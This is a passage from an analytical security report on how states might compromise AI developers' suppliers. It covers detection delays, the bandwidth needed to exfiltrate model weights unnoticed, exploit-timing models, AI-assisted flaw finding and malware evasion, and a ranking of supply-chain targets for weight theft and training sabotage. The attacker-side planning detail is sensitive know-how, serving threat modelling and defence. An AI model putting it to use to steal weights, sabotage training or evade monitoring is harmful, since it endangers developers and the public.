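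Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find a 393-day-old intrusion, they have usually lost the records of how it began. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that network devices have little storage, which leaves investigators with few traces. A victim that can't tell how the intruders got in may not know which weakness to fix.

This is the best public evidence for ranking firmware compromises among the hardest to detect. Ordinary monitoring software also misses most firmware activity, and Mandiant says the software is incompatible with many hypervisors, which matters for clouds because they run on hypervisors. Monitoring software can run on a server with a tampered chip driver, but the driver could interfere with it.

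But the BRICKSTORM intruders needed to send commands to their back door, so the infected devices had to communicate with the internet. Yoder and colleagues advise defenders to look for this traffic, because an appliance's management connection should contact almost nobody except its manufacturer. A frontier developer that blocks or watches such connections ought to find an intruder sooner than a law firm would, so the 393 days are not a reliable forecast for a well-guarded AI cluster.

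### Removal and eviction

Removing a malicious product stops new infections but doesn't shut out an intruder who has already used it to get in. After npm deleted the poisoned axios versions, any machine that had installed one could still have a back door. The monitoring company Datadog describes an earlier attack, known as s1ngularity, in which the malicious packages stayed up for around four hours and revoking the attacker's access took another hour.

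The attackers who compromised Notepad++'s update server lost control of it on 2 September 2025, according to a statement from its hosting company that Notepad++ (2026) published. Nobody had noticed them. They lost control because the company installed routine updates to the server's kernel and firmware. They still had credentials for some internal services and could have used them to redirect updates until the company replaced those credentials on 2 December. Outside experts think the attack had stopped by 10 November.

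Storm-0558 kept breaking into accounts after its victim had discovered it. The Cyber Safety Review Board records that the State Department knew of six compromised accounts by 19 June. The group got into six more between 21 and 24 June, and Microsoft did not invalidate the stolen key until the 24th. The 31 days from first known access to first alert are a minimum, because Microsoft's logs went back only 30 days. They also cover only the period when the group was using the key. If Microsoft is right to suspect that the theft was connected with a 2021 intrusion, the group may have had the key for about two years.

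To prepare for eviction, the BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked through one infected device and kept two or more others in reserve. After one victim began investigating, they installed a new copy of the back door that would stay silent until a set date months later. A company that closed its investigation after finding no suspicious traffic would have missed it.

LiteLLM, like Grafana Labs, had to revise its first conclusions. It marked its October incident as contained on the day it happened, but later warned that some of what it wrote that day was inaccurate or incomplete. It replaced the key that signs its container images two days after the attack.

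### The class or the attackers' carelessness

Vanderlee and Carrera write that malicious open-source packages are often discovered and publicised much more quickly than traditional supply-chain compromises. In the table, most compromised packages were discovered within hours, while compromised vendor updates took weeks or months. But spies who chose their victims selectively carried out most of those vendor attacks, so perhaps compromised packages only seem easier to detect because the people who attack them are careless.

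The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March were careless. Their malware had a bug, and they also drew attention to themselves. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they closed the public warning about the malware, defaced 15 of the organisation's repositories and made 70 private ones public. Trend Micro believes that better-written malware would still have been stealing secrets unnoticed when the company published its analysis. That seems too pessimistic for a package that so many people were watching, but better code would probably have delayed discovery.

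The axios attack is the better test because the attackers were careful. Trend Micro found that they prepared for about 18 hours and that their malware replaced itself with a clean decoy after running. npm still removed the package within three hours. The malware hid the evidence on victims' computers, but anybody could still download and inspect the copy in the registry. Short-lived attacks like this are not unusual. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that of ten supply-chain attacks on open-source software examined by William Woodruff, a software engineer, eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

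So the class does matter, but some open-source attacks have lasted much longer. The xz Utils attacker hid the back door in files that reviewers rarely read, and it went unnoticed for five weeks after it was made public. In 2018 somebody took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and used it to target particular cryptocurrency wallets. Patch Day Alert says that nobody detected it for months. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a package can look normal until it reaches the right environment. Sonatype sells tools for checking packages, but these two cases support its argument.

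Notepad++ is itself an open-source program, and its attackers went undetected for about as long as those behind ShadowHammer. They redirected update requests from chosen users and did not alter the public source code, so a researcher who downloaded the program normally would have received a genuine copy. Kaspersky found infection attempts on only about a dozen of its customers' machines. The attackers also replaced their malware and servers roughly every month, and two of their three methods were not publicly known until Kaspersky (2026) described them in February.

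How soon a compromise is discovered seems to depend mostly on whether outsiders can examine the same file that the victim received, and whether it does anything they would notice. A package registry normally gives everyone the same file, in a fairly readable form. A chip vendor's public driver also reaches many people, but much of it is compiled code that few of them could check. Firmware for a particular server reaches fewer people, and customers can't inspect a cloud provider's internal systems at all. This suggests that an equally careful attacker would expect the least time before discovery with a package, and the most with firmware or a cloud provider's internal systems. That ordering is an inference from how the products reach customers, since nobody has enough cases to measure it.

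Within each class, the attacker's choices can greatly change how long discovery takes. A genuine ASUS certificate and a short list of targets helped hide ShadowHammer. SecurityWeek's *Hijacked Software Update Utility Could Have Impacted Over 1 Million ASUS Users* dates the attack from June to November 2018 and its discovery to January 2019.

OpenAI began refusing very new packages after the axios attack, a defence that relies on people finding poisoned packages quickly. Datadog calculates that a delay of even 12 hours would have stopped both the axios and s1ngularity packages. Many organisations don't wait, and PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest. A delay can also hold back urgent security fixes, so some tools exempt those by default. A delay would have given little protection against the xz Utils and event-stream compromises,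 which went undiscovered for longer than most companies would be willing to wait.

### How much time each aim needs

Malware can copy a laptop's passwords within seconds of installation, so removing a package after two hours may come too late for thousands of people. In October, Martin reports, somebody was trying out Amazon credentials stolen through LiteLLM within about four and a half hours of the upload. PyPI had removed the package after about two hours. Once credentials are stolen, how long the attacker can use them depends on how soon each victim replaces them.

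Research findings don't take much longer to copy. At 1 megabit per second, which is slow even for a home connection, 300 megabytes of code and documents would take 40 minutes. Finding the right documents would probably take longer than copying them.

Model weights are different because of their size. To copy a model of *S* bytes in the *t* seconds before discovery, a thief needs an average rate of at least 8*S*/*t* bits per second. We assume that the model is 2 terabytes and that the thief copies it uncompressed, at a steady rate, for the whole period before discovery.

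| Time before discovery | Taken from | Average rate needed | Data per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | axios | 1.5 gigabits per second | All 2 terabytes at once |
| 31 days | Storm-0558 | 6 megabits per second | 65 gigabytes |
| 122 days | Median for espionage | 1.5 megabits per second | 16 gigabytes |
| 393 days | BRICKSTORM average | 0.5 megabits per second | 5 gigabytes |

A thief with three hours has to send data out of a guarded cluster so fast that any competent monitoring should detect it. With 393 days, the thief only has to send about one high-definition film's worth of data a day. Many offices send far more than that without anyone checking, although it might still raise an alarm at a cluster with almost no legitimate outgoing traffic.

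The calculation assumes that the thief can start copying the weights on the first day, but an intruder would first need time to reach them. If that took 100 of the 122 days, copying the weights in the remaining 22 would require 8.4 megabits per second instead of 1.5. But the thief could also shrink the file by storing each number in the model with 4 bits instead of 16, as engineers often do. This would lower the model's quality somewhat, but it would cut both the file size and the required rate by three quarters.

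The Mercor breach gives a rough idea of how fast an attacker might copy data out of a poorly monitored network. On 6 April, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported an unconfirmed claim by Lapsus$ that it had taken 4 terabytes. If that is true, and the theft began with the LiteLLM compromise of 24 March, the gang averaged at least 28 megabits per second over at most 13 days. At that rate, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take less than a week. A frontier developer presumably monitors its weights more closely than Mercor monitored its files.

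Developers release new models several times a year, so a thief who needs 393 days to steal one may get a model that its maker has already replaced. That model could still be well worth having for a state whose own companies are further behind, but a state that is only a few months behind would need to work faster and accept a higher risk of discovery.

Crude sabotage needs only minutes, but subtle corruption of a training run may have to stay hidden for months. Most of the package attacks in the table would have been discovered too soon for that. Once the malicious version became public knowledge, the AI developer could have checked whether its cluster had installed it and restarted training from an earlier copy of the model. A compromised driver, firmware or control plane would be much more likely to go unnoticed for that long.

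A state that wants quiet access would prefer a compromise that goes undiscovered for longer. It might combine two routes, using a compromised package to steal an administrator's password and then maintaining access through a device that nobody monitors. It would have to move quickly, because once the package was discovered, the developer would look for anything else the intruder had touched.

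## What an attack uses up, and how AI changes the price

How much an attacker loses when an attack is discovered varies enormously between routes. If someone discovers a package attack made from a throwaway account, the attacker may lose only an afternoon's work. A state caught tampering with a chip vendor's releases could lose years of preparation and every other operation that relied on the same access. The second disagreement between the rival views is whether a state would use its best tools on a shared supplier at all, or save them and use something easier to replace.

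In 2026 AI made software flaws much easier to find. As a result, some of the resources an attack uses up are now much easier to get, while others are almost as hard to get as before.

### What discovery destroys

The best-known thing an attacker can use up is a zero-day. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites prices that the exploit buyer Crowdfense reportedly offered in 2024, ranging from up to $3 million for a way into the Chrome browser to $7 million for one into an iPhone. At those prices, the buyer expects an exclusive, reliable tool, which may combine several flaws. The figures don't cover chip drivers or server firmware, but they give some idea of what a state loses when a supplier fixes a flaw.

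A zero-day keeps some value after someone detects an attack that uses it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research showing that such flaws then stay unpatched for a median of nine days. After that, customers need time to install the fix.

A stolen signing key can lose its value faster than a flaw, because the supplier can revoke the key as soon as it learns of the theft. The key is also harder to replace. An attacker who loses a flaw can study the product to look for another, but this won't reveal a second key if the supplier protects its keys properly. When Microsoft invalidated the key Storm-0558 had been using, the group went back to phishing.

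Access to a supplier takes time to rebuild, and losing it hurts the attacker more when it exposes more developers. If a tampered driver exposes four developers and one discovers it, the vendor will warn the other three, and the attacker will lose all four, possibly before it has taken anything from some of them. An attacker that expects discovery soon therefore has a reason to take what it can from all four at once.

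An attacker can also lose its methods. When a security company publishes its findings, everyone else can search for the same signs, so one discovery may expose operations unrelated to the first victim. This happened to the Equation Group's disk tool when Kaspersky described it in 2015.

Finally, a government that gets caught may face diplomatic retaliation. In April 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled ten diplomats, partly over SolarWinds. How much retaliation harms a state varies widely. North Korea already faces such heavy sanctions that one more accusation probably matters little to it, whereas China has trade and negotiations to protect. The risk of retaliation also depends on whether investigators can work out who was responsible.

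### The years lost on xz Utils

The attempt to put a back door in xz Utils is the best public example of an attacker losing time. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, helpful patches, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, by the software engineer Russ Cox. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by this contributor across several projects. Meanwhile other people, probably also using false identities, pressed the lead maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in March 2023 built a release for the first time.

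*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the first malicious change to January 2024 and finds malicious code in only eight of the contributor's changes. Most of the rest looked like normal open-source work. The first tampered release came out on 24 February, and the public warning followed on 29 March. After about 28 months of preparation, the attacker had five weeks to benefit from it. Even then there were few victims to exploit. The engineer who found the back door noted, in a message quoted by TechTarget, that the Linux distributions that had adopted the tampered versions had mostly put them only in pre-release software.

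Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, though many people suspect a state because the operation took such patience. It may not have cost much money, since one or two skilled engineers could have done the visible work within the $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation. But no amount of money can recover the 28 months spent on it. A state can reduce the risk of such a loss by running several false contributors at once, and it may well have others in place. Some of those may have become less useful after the discovery, since maintainers now have good reason to distrust helpful strangers.

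### When to use a tool that may not survive

A state that holds such a tool can either use it now and risk losing it, or save it for something more important. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice.

Each year the owner learns how much is at stake, such as how valuable a rival's newest technology is. It uses the tool only if the stakes reach a threshold that it has set in advance. The value of the tool, *V*, is then

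*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*

Here *p* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *G* is the average gain when they do. The discount factor *w* shows how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. *S*, which Axelrod and Iliev call stealth, is the chance that the tool still works a year later if the owner uses it. *P*, or persistence, is the chance that it still works a year later if the owner keeps it in reserve. The first half of the formula covers the years in which the owner uses the tool, and the second half covers the years in which it waits. Solving for *V* gives

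*V* = *pG* / [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and *w* is 0.9. An owner that sets the threshold at 4 uses the tool in half of all years and gains an average of 5 per use. If *S* is 0.2 and *P* is 0.95, the tool is worth 2.5 / 0.4825, or 5.18. The same calculation for other thresholds and tools gives these values, with the best in each column in bold.

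| Threshold for use | *S* = 0.2, *P* = 0.95 | *S* = 0.2, *P* = 0.8 | *S* = 0.7, *P* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always use) | 4.27 | 4.27 | **9.46** |
| 2 | 4.71 | 4.57 | 9.39 |
| 3 | 5.04 | **4.69** | 8.82 |
| 4 | **5.18** | 4.55 | 7.69 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 3.99 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 2.70 | 3.39 |

A tool that stays usable for a long time if unused, but probably won't survive use, is worth saving for a year when the stakes are at least 4. If it would become unusable sooner, the owner should use it once the stakes reach 3. If it is likely to survive use, the owner should use it every year, whatever the stakes. The best threshold is often only slightly better than the ones next to it, so the model is more useful for working out which way an attacker should adjust than for predicting exactly what the attacker will do.

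Selective activation raises *S*. A state that had compromised a chip vendor might reasonably start at once if it touched only a few machines, but it should wait for a model it badly wanted if it expected to be discovered quickly.

Rare, very large stakes favour waiting. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy for the tool in the middle column is to wait for 16 or 32, which come up one year in three. The stakes in international crises are probably more like these than like the rolls of a die. But a government that thinks the next few years will decide who leads in AI should care much less about later gains. Lowering *w* from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the best threshold for the tool in the first column from 4 to 2.

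Axelrod and Iliev also apply the model to past cases. They think Stuxnet had low persistence because it depended on four zero-days. If each flaw has a 90% chance of lasting a year, and the chances are independent, there is only a 66% chance that all four last. An attack that needs several flaws to get from an application down to a chip's firmware would have the same problem, so its owner would have more reason to use it soon.

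Axelrod and Iliev's most useful case for shared suppliers is a trade embargo rather than a cyberattack. In September 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, China stopped exporting rare-earth materials, which electronics makers need. China controlled 97% of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China couldn't use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for something more important. If a state openly sabotaged AI developers through one chip vendor, the developers might respond similarly, by buying more chips from other vendors and checking every update. Quiet theft would be less likely to provoke this response, at least until somebody noticed.

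In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the stakes are too vague to measure and that the model leaves out the harm an attacker suffers after discovery. Their example is the damage to American relations with Germany after the reported bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In their version, the attacker gains something each year while the tool works and loses something each year after it fails. They ask when the attacker should start.

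If the yearly gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the best choice in the model is to use the tool immediately or never. With *w* at 0.9, *S* at 0.2 and constant amounts, immediate use is worthwhile only if the yearly gain is more than about seven times the yearly loss. With *S* at 0.7, the gain needs to be only 2.7 times the loss. A state with little diplomatic standing to lose would therefore use tools that a state with more to lose would leave unused.

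Paulson and Griffin also simulate gains that rise and fall at random, and find that larger swings favour earlier use. That result is weaker guidance, because they pick the best date after seeing how each simulation turned out, which a real attacker can't do.

### How long hoarded flaws used to last

Before AI became good at finding flaws, zero-days often lasted for years. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-days from a group that researched and exploited them. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. After finding a flaw, the group typically took 22 days to write a working exploit.

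Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the chance that someone else will independently find a given flaw at 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. It warns that the sample was small and may not be typical.

These figures give rough values of *P*. If a flaw had the same chance of surviving each year, an average life of 6.9 years would put *P* at about 0.87. Counting only the risk of independent discovery would put it at 0.94. For a tool with *S* at 0.2, the best threshold would then be 3 or 4, so a state in 2017 had good reason to stockpile flaws and wait.

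### AI makes replacements cheaper

An attacker that can quickly find another flaw has less reason to protect the one it has. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model produced several dozen findings in a thousand runs, for under $20,000 in total. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that each finding cost at most $833 if there were 24 of them, or $417 if there were 48. They add that a finding needs much more work to become a usable tool. An earlier Anthropic model needed several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, to produce two crude browser exploits, and those worked only with some of the browser's protections removed.

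This gap has narrowed. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview can search a program for flaws and return a working exploit with little human guidance. It was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but the simulated network had no defenders. A tool used against a frontier developer has to work reliably and undetected on unfamiliar machines, which probably still takes a lot of expert testing.

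Attackers already use AI to find flaws. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes what Google believes is the first zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and told the supplier. The report also describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits. In November, AI agents run by suspected Chinese hackers found a zero-day and used it to take full control of a university's server, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

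Malware is also getting easier to replace. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that the company links to Midnight Blizzard, the group that had earlier read Microsoft's corporate email. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote any that was detected until the products missed it. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, who used to force attackers to spend time on new tools. That seems right where defenders recognise malware by its code, but it is less true where they look for unusual behaviour, such as large transfers out of a cluster.

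### AI also shortens the life of a hoard

AI also helps suppliers find the flaws that states have been saving. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of organisations that included NVIDIA, AWS, Google and Microsoft, which are among the suppliers that frontier developers share most. Mosk found that the large American companies in the project more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese technology companies, which couldn't use the model. On average, each of these American companies went from publishing about four internally discovered flaws a month to 32.

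Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Most of these flaws would never have been much use to a spy. Pesoli and colleagues cite an estimate that, by the end of 2025, attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws published that year.

The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, expects suppliers to find and fix flaws that governments have held for years, and intelligence agencies to lose sources as a result. Mosk's data don't yet show this happening. The American companies had about four zero-days a month that attackers were already exploiting, and the number didn't change significantly after the companies got the model. Mosk points out that attackers had developed most of those exploits before April, so any decline would take time to appear. With so few cases,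 the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Mosk found that companies dealt with reported flaws as quickly as before, but that measurement covers only flaws they had fixed and disclosed. Participants in the project reported more than 10,000 serious flaws to Anthropic in the first month, while the rise in disclosures was only about 470 a month. Aspen Digital, a policy group, likewise concludes that faster discovery hasn't led to faster repair. A flaw that a state plans to use could still work months after the supplier learns of it.

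Once the fix comes out, it can help other attackers. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the system did this without human help. This makes it riskier for an AI developer to delay driver updates as a precaution against tampering. An exposed zero-day also keeps some value against customers who are slow to patch, although other attackers can now exploit the same flaw.

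The effect differs by country. Chinese and Russian companies can't use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws, so an American agency's exploit for Huawei's chip software may last longer than a Chinese agency's exploit for NVIDIA's. That would give China more reason than the United States to use its exploits soon. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that any state with a lot of computing power may have an advantage, because it could run its own large-scale searches for flaws.

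### Which effect is stronger

In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more effort to find flaws would lower persistence, so owners would use their tools sooner and prices would fall. Prices haven't obviously fallen. Their paper mentions more than $100,000 for the most valuable exploits, far less than Crowdfense offered ten years later. Pesoli and colleagues attribute the rise to products becoming harder to break into. These prices predate the AI models of 2026, so they don't settle what will happen now.

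The model leaves out replacement tools, but they are easy to add. Let *r* be the chance that a state that has lost its tool has an equally good one by the following year. A state's chance of having a working tool that year is then *S* + (1 − *S*)*r* if it used the old one and *P* + (1 − *P*)*r* if it didn't. The starting point is the middle column of the table, where the best threshold is 3.

| Change | Best threshold | Value at that threshold |
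|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4.69 |
| Suppliers fix flaws sooner (*P* falls from 0.8 to 0.5) | 2 | 4.30 |
| The state replaces half of its lost tools within a year (*r* = 0.5) | 3 | 8.11 |
| Both | 2 | 7.62 |

Replacement makes the programme much more valuable but has less effect on timing, because it helps a state that waits as well as one that acts. In this example, *r* has to exceed about 0.63 before the threshold falls to 2. Faster fixing gives the state a more immediate reason to act. The inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that replacing a flaw takes no money or effort. Still, if AI has both effects, we should expect states to use more of their flaws on targets of moderate importance.

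*Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, an online discussion, gives some reasons to doubt that agencies and hackers will rush to use the flaws they hold. AI may find different flaws from the ones that agencies value most. An important target may be worth so much more than an ordinary one that waiting is still worthwhile. States that expect to have good AI tools of their own may feel less need to use the flaws they already hold. The first reason is the most doubtful now that suppliers are searching so much of their code, but the second is hard to dismiss when the target is a frontier model.

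### What AI does not replace

Cheaper flaws matter less if the state wouldn't have used one against the supplier anyway. Pesoli and colleagues argue that an attacker trying to get into a package registry or build system will often find it cheaper to buy stolen credentials, phish a maintainer or recruit an insider. Most known supplier attacks fit this pattern. In the Russian operation that Anthropic describes, the group used stolen administrator credentials at companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach hotel guests. Security Affairs' *Google GTIG* reports that Chinese groups used more zero-days in 2025 than any other state's hackers, often against network devices at the edge of an organisation. Such attacks usually hit the target directly rather than through a supplier, though the count probably misses the exploits that states used most quietly.

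A sensible state would probably break into a supplier with tools it could do without and save its rarer ones until it was close to the model weights. In that kind of operation, the flaws that AI makes easy to find are only a small part of the value the attack uses up.

Trust is harder to replace. AI can write patches and friendly messages for dozens of fake contributors, so an operation like the one against xz Utils would take much less labour today. But AI still can't give a new account a two-year history. It's unclear whether maintainers have become harder to deceive. They have more reason to be suspicious, but AI-generated bug reports have also added to their work, and an overworked maintainer may welcome help from anyone competent.

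AI doesn't restore a cancelled signing key or lost access to a vendor's systems either. It might help an intruder break in again, but the vendor will be watching by then. Nor does AI reduce the diplomatic consequences, which could become more serious if governments come to see frontier models as strategic assets. A state that uses another country's AI service also takes on a new risk, that the provider will detect its operation and report it. Anthropic disrupted the Russian operation and passed what it had learned to the authorities. A state can avoid that risk by running a model on its own machines.

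For each route, the table gives a rough judgement of what a careful state would lose and how far AI helps to replace it.

| Route | Main losses after discovery | What AI makes cheaper | What stays expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip drivers | Access to the vendor's releases or signing key, and often several victims at once | Finding flaws in the genuine driver | Getting back inside the vendor |
| Firmware | Several flaws, and tools built for particular components | Adapting those tools to new components | Reaching the hardware or its supplier again |
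| Cloud control planes | A provider's signing key or internal access, or only a password if the attacker entered through one customer | Phishing for passwords | Another provider-wide key |
| Open-source packages | A throwaway account, or years of work by a false contributor | Malware, patches and messages | A trusted history |
| Direct routes | A flaw in a network device, or a recruited employee | Finding flaws and writing deceptive messages | Another willing insider |

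As AI makes software flaws easier to find, more of what a state risks losing in an attack consists of keys, insiders and trusted positions. A vendor can therefore make attacks harder, in ways that AI does little to offset, by regularly replacing its signing keys and limiting who can change a release. But a state that already holds a trusted position has more reason to use it sparingly, which also makes it harder to detect.

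## How the ranking changes with the attacker's aim and the victim's defences

How sparingly a state uses a compromised supplier should depend on its aim. A state that wants to steal a model may be satisfied with one good one, whereas a state that sabotages only one developer leaves its competitors free to carry on. The five classes of supplier therefore rank differently for different aims, and the ranking changes again when the victims improve their defences.

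### How much reach is worth

Suppose a compromised product reaches *n* developers, and the attacker has a chance *a* of succeeding at each one. If the outcomes are independent, a thief fails everywhere with chance (1 − *a*)^*n*, so its chance of robbing at least one developer is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

The thief's chance of success levels off as *n* grows. If *a* is 0.3, a second developer adds 0.21 to that chance, but a fifth adds only 0.07. A saboteur who wants to damage every developer can expect to succeed at *n* × *a* of them, so the fifth adds as much as the first.

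Someone at each infected site might also notice the attack. If the chance of discovery at each site is *d*, and one discovery ends the operation, the attack stays hidden with chance (1 − *d*)^*n*. Multiplying this chance by the thief's or the saboteur's figure, with *a* = 0.3, gives the results below.

| Developers infected | Chance of robbing at least one | The same, undiscovered, if *d* = 0.1 | The same, undiscovered, if *d* = 0.2 | Expected number sabotaged, undiscovered, if *d* = 0.2 |
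|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

The thief does better infecting five developers than two when *d* is 0.1 (0.49 to 0.41), but better infecting two than five when *d* is 0.2 (0.33 to 0.27). The saboteur still does better with four or five when *d* is 0.2.

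The same arithmetic can be used to compare a chip driver that reaches four developers with a cloud control plane that reaches two. If *a* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.1 for both, the driver is the better target for a thief. The control plane becomes an equally good target if its power to copy disks and open network routes raises its *a* to 0.38. For a saboteur who has to stay hidden, its *a* would have to rise to 0.49 to match the driver. Reach is therefore a fairly weak reason for a thief to prefer drivers, but a much stronger one for a saboteur.

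### When one developer's luck affects the others

Outcomes at different developers are rarely independent. If all five use the same chips, the same monitoring product and a similar cluster design, an attack that works at one will probably work at the rest. In the extreme case, it succeeds either everywhere or nowhere. A thief's chance of success then stays at 30% however many developers it infects, so extra reach doesn't help it. A saboteur who wants to stop the whole industry benefits greatly, because its chance of hitting all five rises from about one in 400 to 30%.

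Selective activation lets an attacker reach more developers with little extra exposure. Suppose a tampered update reaches all five developers but does nothing until the attacker activates it, and each dormant copy has only a 1% chance of discovery. After looking around, the attacker activates it only at the two developers where the chance of success is 0.5 each. Even with *d* at 0.2 for those two, the attacker has a 0.47 chance of stealing from at least one of them undiscovered, which is higher than any value in that column of the table. Wide reach is then valuable mainly because it gives the attacker a choice of victims.

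A popular product also goes to many customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. If 10,000 of them receive a dormant copy and each has a one in 10,000 chance of noticing it, the attack has a 37% chance of staying hidden. The 63% chance of discovery is higher than the risk from all five developers combined when *d* is 0.1. An attacker can reduce this risk by sending the tampered version only to chosen customers, as in the Notepad++ attack, but that requires control over how the supplier delivers updates.

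The formula for staying hidden also assumes that the first developer to discover the attack warns the others in time. If nobody warned anyone, a thief who infected all five developers would have a 0.75 chance of stealing from at least one that never noticed, even with *d* at 0.2. With immediate warnings, the thief's chance of stealing from at least one without being discovered would fall to 0.27. Real warnings are late and incomplete, so the benefit would be smaller, but it could still be large for an arrangement that requires only some meetings and a secure mailing list.

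Experts seem to agree. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker works for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could bring Irregular business, though incident sharing isn't among the examples it gives.

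### Five classes and three aims

The ratings below are this report's own judgements, based on the evidence for each class, and somebody else could reasonably change several of them. The three middle columns rate how useful a compromise would be once achieved, including how long it might last. The last column rates how hard it would be to achieve. All the ratings assume defences like today's. The reviews that Faisal describes put OpenAI's and Anthropic's current defences at about level three of five on RAND's scale.

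| Class | Theft of weights | Sabotage | Lasting access | Difficulty of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer services | Medium: they hold code and credentials that may lead to the weights | Medium: an intruder could alter code, but reviewers may notice | Medium: customers can't inspect the service, but they can replace their credentials | Medium: large services have security teams, but one add-on led to a breach at GitHub |
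| Open-source packages | Medium: they can steal passwords, but defenders usually find them within hours | Medium: some run inside training clusters, but anybody can examine them | Low: the malicious copy is usually public | Low: criminals do it repeatedly |
| Cloud control planes | High: they can copy a disk and open a route out | High: they can stop machines and delete data | Medium: customers see little of the provider's systems, but logs may expose an intruder | High at the provider, medium through a customer's account |
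| Chip drivers | Medium: they can read weights in use, but need another way to get them out | High: they can alter calculations at four or more developers | Medium: each update can renew the access, but also reaches many customers | High: there are few vendors, and they guard their releases |
| Firmware | Low: it needs adapting to each component, and a well-run management network blocks its best way out | Medium: it can disable servers, but one supplier may reach few developers | High: it survives reinstallation, and few tools monitor it | Medium: some suppliers are small, but updates are rare |

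*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, calls threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centres face, which supports the high rating for firmware. It also finds that AI chips, with their drivers and firmware, often lack sufficient monitoring, so the medium rating for lasting access through drivers may be too low.

The sabotage ratings for control planes and drivers are both high, but for different kinds of damage. An intruder in a control plane can do crude damage quickly. Large clusters already recover from a lot of similar disruption, because their hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so they can resume after a failure. Crude sabotage is therefore much more serious if the intruder can also delete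 or alter the checkpoints.

A driver is better suited to subtle damage. Some faulty chips occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error, which Guo and Tomlinson count among the existing threats to training. If a driver introduced a few such errors, they might be mistaken for hardware faults. Nobody knows how reliably an attacker could use them to give a finished model a particular flaw, and random errors might only waste time.

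Some evidence suggests that an attacker could change a model's behaviour by compromising the infrastructure it runs on. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a demonstration with NVIDIA in which a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in such results, but NVIDIA had less obvious reason to help show that machines like its own were vulnerable. The demonstration is moderate evidence that this kind of sabotage is possible, but it does not show whether a state has tried it.

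### Which ratings change the order

A state that hasn't decided what it wants might weight all three aims equally. If high counts as three, medium as two and low as one, control planes score eight, drivers seven, developer services and firmware six each, and packages five. Changing one rating by one step can create or break a tie, but it can't reverse the order of two classes with different scores. Two changes could put drivers ahead of control planes, for instance if theft through drivers rose to high and sabotage through control planes fell to medium.

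These totals are crude, because the difference between medium and high may be much larger than the difference between low and medium. They also leave out how hard it is to get in, which changes the order more than any other rating. Packages score five and control planes eight, so packages become the better first target if an attempt through them is more than 1.6 times as likely to succeed. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the real ratio is much higher. A state could reasonably consider a control plane the most valuable target to control and still attack a package first.

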